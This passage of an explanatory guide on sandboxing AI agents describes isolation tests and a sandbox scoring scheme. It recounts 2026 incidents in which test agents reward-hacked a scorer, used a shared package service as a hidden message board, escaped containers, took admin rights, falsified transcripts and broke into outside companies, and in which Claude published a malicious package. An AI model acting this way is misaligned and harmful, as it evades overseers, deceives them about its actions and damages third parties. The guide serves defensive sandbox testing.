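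Payments also need a check beforehand, since the shop can recover a settled payment only if the recipient cooperates. Deleting the only copy of something also needs a check, but the shop can move such a deletion into a lower class by making a backup first.

The backups need the strictest protection, because every other way of undoing a change may depend on them. One report that Zhong and colleagues collected describes an agent that deleted large numbers of files and then crashed, destroying the checkpoints it needed to recover them. The shop should keep its backups under an account that neither the agent nor the release server can use, and an employee should occasionally restore one to check that it works.

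## Testing whether the isolation holds

The limits on a sandbox need testing in practice, because a faulty network rule can look correct in a settings file. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had reached the internet during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents went through a service that the company had provided for installing packages, and Anthropic's used a connection that the company thought was closed.

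### What to try before relying on a sandbox

SC Media's September 2026 commentary *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* advises firms to test what an agent does when its task is blocked, a tool fails or untrusted text contains instructions to do something else. It also advises them to verify that the system stops forbidden actions, since a policy that the agent is expected to follow may not prevent those actions.

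The shop can do much of this without any hacking skills. An employee runs a few harmless commands that the rules forbid, in the agent's own environment and with the agent's accounts:

| What to check | What the employee does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| File limits | Tries to open a marker file outside the permitted folders | The sandbox refuses, and the log shows the attempt |
| Network limits | Requests a page from a server the shop owns but has not put on the allowlist | The request never reaches the server |
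| Separation of runs | Saves a marked note wherever one run can write, then looks for it from another run | The other run can't find it |
| Stopping | Starts a background process and a scheduled job, then uses the emergency stop | Both end, and the run's credentials no longer work |
| Alarms | Makes a forbidden request at the weekend without warning the staff on duty | Somebody stops the run within the agreed time |

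The employee should repeat the tests for every service the sandbox can contact and for the services behind those. The shop has already listed them to work out the code's full reach. SC Media's commentary counts every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output as part of the boundary. Package services are easy to overlook because they seem read-only. If a package service stores data from each run's requests where other runs can see it, one run can leave messages there for another.

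The emergency stop has to work from outside the environment, without going through the agent or its reviewer. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code's auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the automatic reviewer blocked the command.

These tests find missing or misconfigured limits, but not flaws that nobody knows about. They also go out of date. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It is building tools that use its own models to test its research systems regularly. The shop can at least turn the file, network and separation tests into a script that runs every night.

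### A score for each layer

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* scores a sandbox on seven separate layers because the word "sandboxed" alone reveals so little. It appeared in March 2026, and its first version is still awaiting community review. Each score has two digits. The digit before the point is the strength of the limit, meaning how hard it is to get around:

- 0: there is no limit.
- 1: the code can simply ignore the limit.
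- 2: software enforces the limit, though an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and the process can't undo it.
- 4: the thing at risk isn't in the sandbox at all, such as a password that never enters it.

The digit after the point is the granularity, where 0 means no control, 1 means on or off, 2 means a list of what is allowed or blocked, and 3 means separate rules for each resource. Products are also labelled with the systems they run on. Here are the published scores for the hosted service E2B, Claude Code and nono, a sandbox tool that runs on the user's own machine. A dash means the product doesn't cover that layer.

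| Layer | E2B | Claude Code | nono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the host | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Limits on memory, processor and disk | 4.2 | – | – |
| File access | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Network access | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Credentials | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Control of destructive actions | – | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Logs | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The taxonomy also links seven threats to the layers that should stop them. The rule for data theft requires a strength of at least 2 for files, network and credentials. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an article by the head of the company Coder, explains this rule. E2B has a strong virtual machine but fails because code inside it can read any password stored there. Claude Code fails for the same reason, and nono passes.

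Since no product does well on every layer, the taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score for each layer. Adding the tool Warden to E2B raises the strength for credentials from 1 to 2, so the combination passes the data-theft rule. For two controls with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, the combined score is $\max(s_1, s_2)$, which is reasonable if every request has to pass both controls. But if the code can choose between two routes, it only has to get past the weaker control, so the combined strength is $\min(s_1, s_2)$. For example, a strict proxy adds little if the code can also reach the internet through a package service.

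Coder's chief executive likes the scheme but says it has no layer for responses to a containment failure, such as an emergency stop or automatic replacement of credentials. He also says it scores whether logs exist and how hard they are to tamper with, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. He adds that nearly all the published scores come from documentation, not hands-on testing. A buyer should therefore treat a score as a set of claims to check, and the project includes a program for checking them on a real sandbox.

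OpenAI's incident depended on separate runs being able to write to the same service. None of the seven layers deals specifically with this, though the scores for file and network access touch on it.

### The package service OpenAI's runs shared

In OpenAI's research environment, each run had its own container. Some runs trained models, and others tested how well models could hack. In one of the tests, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability.

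The containers were not supposed to fetch packages directly from the internet. They got them from JFrog's Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own systems, and many runs used the same credential for it. Artifactory stored what agents wrote there, and agents in other runs could read it. Artifactory was on the allowlist and could itself contact the internet, so it was a possible indirect route from the containers to the internet.

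OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message there, asking for a file that its task needs |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and a team at OpenAI notices messages and forbidden internet access |
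| 27 June | An alarm leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4–6 July | Agents' traffic brings Artifactory down, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board in the rebuilt Artifactory |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
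| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | After another alarm, OpenAI stops the tests and finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

The agents ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

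Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never joined the board.

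The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI supplied the data for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", so the counts are approximate. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens calls the companies' explanations plausible but says outsiders can't fully verify them without more detail.

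### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's monitoring produced warnings. A team noticed the messages on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes that the team did nothing about them (Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). On 27 June, responders followed an alarm to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

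On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI had a new copy running early the next day. But the incident leaders didn't realise that the messages between agents mattered, so the hacking tests resumed without anyone separating the runs.

The rebuild removed the shared credential from new research runs and blocked the routes that agents had used before. A new message board still appeared because, as Wijk and colleagues explain, the permissions agents needed to install packages were enough to let them leave messages. A test with a marked note, like the one in the table for the shop, could have revealed this before the tests resumed, provided the tester tried everything an agent was allowed to do when installing packages.

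Green also criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape one of Artifactory's containers. The same day, agents running on another model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator rights. Ending a run is therefore not enough to contain its effects if what it left behind stays in a shared service. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

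Reviewing the logs once a day would have been too slow. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one worker program to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI stopped the tests more than eleven days after its agents regained internet access.

### What impossible tasks did to the agents

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to appear there than one of the other 700:

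$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

At least some of the unsolved tasks are impossible, because nobody can exploit the named flaw in the way the task requires. The test's developers didn't intend this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that looked for a way to cheat.

Impossibility alone may not explain the factor of 47. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, and an agent probably works longest on a task it can't solve. Training mattered too, because OpenAI's system had rewarded some agents for finding unintended ways to finish their training tasks when tools failed or the internet was unavailable. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the attack.

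A sandbox test should therefore include a task that the agent can't complete. The shop could give the agent the working-days calculation without the list of public holidays, and see whether it reports the missing list, invents dates or looks for another way to get them. A test with only solvable tasks could easily miss this behaviour. Made-up orders are enough for this test.

### What OpenAI changed

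On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and required all runs in the affected research environment to use small virtual machines. It also cut off their outbound network access at first, and later removed Artifactory from the environment completely. The lasting design in OpenAI's report has three main parts:

- High-risk or untrusted code has to run in a virtual machine.
- Two separate layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding group of machines.
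- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the supporting services that the code can still reach.

A second network layer helps only if it can still work when the first fails. Suppose each layer misses one escape attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same attempt with probability $0.01 \times 0.01$, or one in 10,000. But if both make an exception for the same package service, an agent that takes over that service gets past both. Something similar happened on 9 July, after an agent had escaped from its container into the surrounding virtual machine. OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet, but it then got past them through Artifactory, a package service.

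A virtual machine for every run wouldn't have prevented the message board either, because agents could have written to Artifactory from inside their virtual machines. Of the three changes, the one to supporting services most directly addresses how the agents communicated. Docker's *17,600 Actions* also recommends controlling every path that lets an agent write something lasting and comparing activity across runs. Docker sells sandboxes, but its advice fits the evidence here.

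OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the teams on duty can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI is working on systems that end a test automatically if nobody responds, and on tools to stop all runs of a certain type at once.

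OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that claim when it already understood the case. Staff had also seen warnings weeks earlier and let the tests continue, so the rule to pause when in doubt may matter more than an earlier alert.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents falsified small parts, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records. A firm can check its own records by comparing the agent's transcript with a log that the execution environment keeps separately.

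Ordinary users of OpenAI's products run its models under different conditions from the company's own testers. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when OpenAI used the harness and instructions from its coding product. That is encouraging, although OpenAI was testing its own safeguards. In late September, Green reported that OpenAI had paused some training after another agent reached an outside chatbot. So the fixes had either missed a route to outside systems or not yet been applied to every run.

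### Anthropic's open connection and other cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April 2026, according to its own disclosure, which Willison quotes. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but there was a connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner.

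Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise and broke into them. It targeted one company because that company had the same name as a fictional one in the test. In the most serious incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site for Python packages. Automated scanning led to its removal after about an hour, but by then the package had run on 15 real systems, including those of a security company that installs new packages to check them.

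Huang (2026), in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, classes Anthropic's case as an operations failure and OpenAI's as an alignment failure, meaning that the model's behaviour was at fault. The first label fits Anthropic's case well, but OpenAI's case fits both. One request to an outside server before the test began could have revealed Anthropic's open connection.

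Watching normal runs would probably not have revealed it. Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, and at that rate a trial of 1,000 runs has only about a 4% chance of including an incident. The rate was presumably higher among runs that had a connection, but the example still shows why somebody should deliberately try to cross the boundary instead of waiting for an agent to do it.

The same applies to a vendor's clean record. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* states that none of the company's offensive agents has escaped its sandbox, and credits seven independent layers of control. CrowdStrike sells security products, and the value of such a record depends on the number of attempts. If the chance of an escape is $p$ per run, the probability of $n$ runs without one is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p \approx 3/n$. A record of 1,000 clean runs therefore can't reliably rule out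 a rate of three escapes per 1,000, and a more capable model may have a higher rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported another kind of incident from its security tests of the two companies' models. According to the Harvard Gazette, agents created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. File and network tests don't cover this risk, because an agent can deceive a person over a connection it has permission to use.

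Later disclosures also involve software next to a sandbox. On 31 October 2026, Willison described a flaw that the firm Parameter Labs had found in ChatGPT. ChatGPT displays generated web pages in a restricted part of the browser window, and a component on the surrounding page accepted messages from that part without enough checks. An attacker could have shared a conversation that exposed the private data of any signed-in user who opened it. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward.

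In November, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers that keep the harness outside the sandbox, with an optional proxy for allowlists and credentials. A small firm can try them but must still test its own settings.

### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

Coder's chief executive argues in TechRadar that the word "escape" distracts from how badly many sandboxes are built, and that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured one. His company sells development environments, so it benefits from this view. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek goes further in a comment that Willison quotes. He believes a freely available model from 2025, with the right harness, could get out of a sandbox like OpenAI's and attack most networks.

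Known mistakes at OpenAI and Anthropic support much of this. OpenAI gave many runs the same credential, let them share a service that connected to the internet, and kept testing after several warnings. Anthropic didn't know that its environment was online. Coder's chief executive scored OpenAI's environment from public statements and guessed a strength of 0 or 1 for credentials. OpenAI later reported the shared credential, which is consistent with such a low score.

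However, OpenAI's agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Correct settings can limit what an agent gains from such a flaw, but they can't remove the flaw. Nobody has rerun the incident in a better sandbox, or with Ptacek's model from 2025, so both men's claims about what would have happened are informed guesses.

Other critics doubt the strength of the boundary. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a tester's finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine offers a capable agent too much to attack. A reader's comment under the post quotes a further passage, in which the agent crashed a machine running Firecracker but couldn't escape. This fits with Firecracker emulating few devices. One person's test is weak evidence of how often virtual machines fail. But it does suggest that a firm testing models for their hacking ability should choose a virtual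 machine with as few parts as possible, and that an environment with the taxonomy's top score for isolation can still be attacked.

Green's objection would apply even to a perfect boundary. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green calls the OpenAI incident "the two halves of a worm". A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to the next. One half is a message that takes control of an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the message on. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes used Artifactory to leave each other instructions, which changed what the recipients did. Green argues that email, shared documents and chat, which personal agents have to read to be useful, could carry instructions between them in the same way.

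The message board is good evidence that text can draw agents in separate environments into an attack, but weaker evidence that a worm could spread among personal agents. OpenAI's agents had similar tasks, came from a few models and ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating injections, but writes that nobody has yet seen one in real use.

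Permitted access can also do harm in ordinary use. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent that had legitimate access to a gym's booking system and cancelled a reservation it should not have touched. The system limited which functions the agent could call, but not whose bookings it could change. Restricting the agent's permission to one customer's bookings would have prevented the cancellation, which no sandbox would have done.

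OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that the company's product can't rule out the risk that a trusted program will later run altered files. OpenAI therefore relies on both training the model and restricting it.

The three criticisms need different measures. Testing the settings finds mistakes like Anthropic's, a smaller virtual machine gives an agent less to attack, and narrower permissions limit what it can do through the connections it is allowed to use. The shop's agent calculates delays and has no reason to attack its own sandbox, so mistakes in the settings are the shop's most likely problem.

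The shop can still limit the spread of worms. Its mail service sends only fixed wording, so an agent that has read a malicious comment can't forward it to customers or to the agents that read their email. Letting the agent add a personal sentence to each message would remove this protection.
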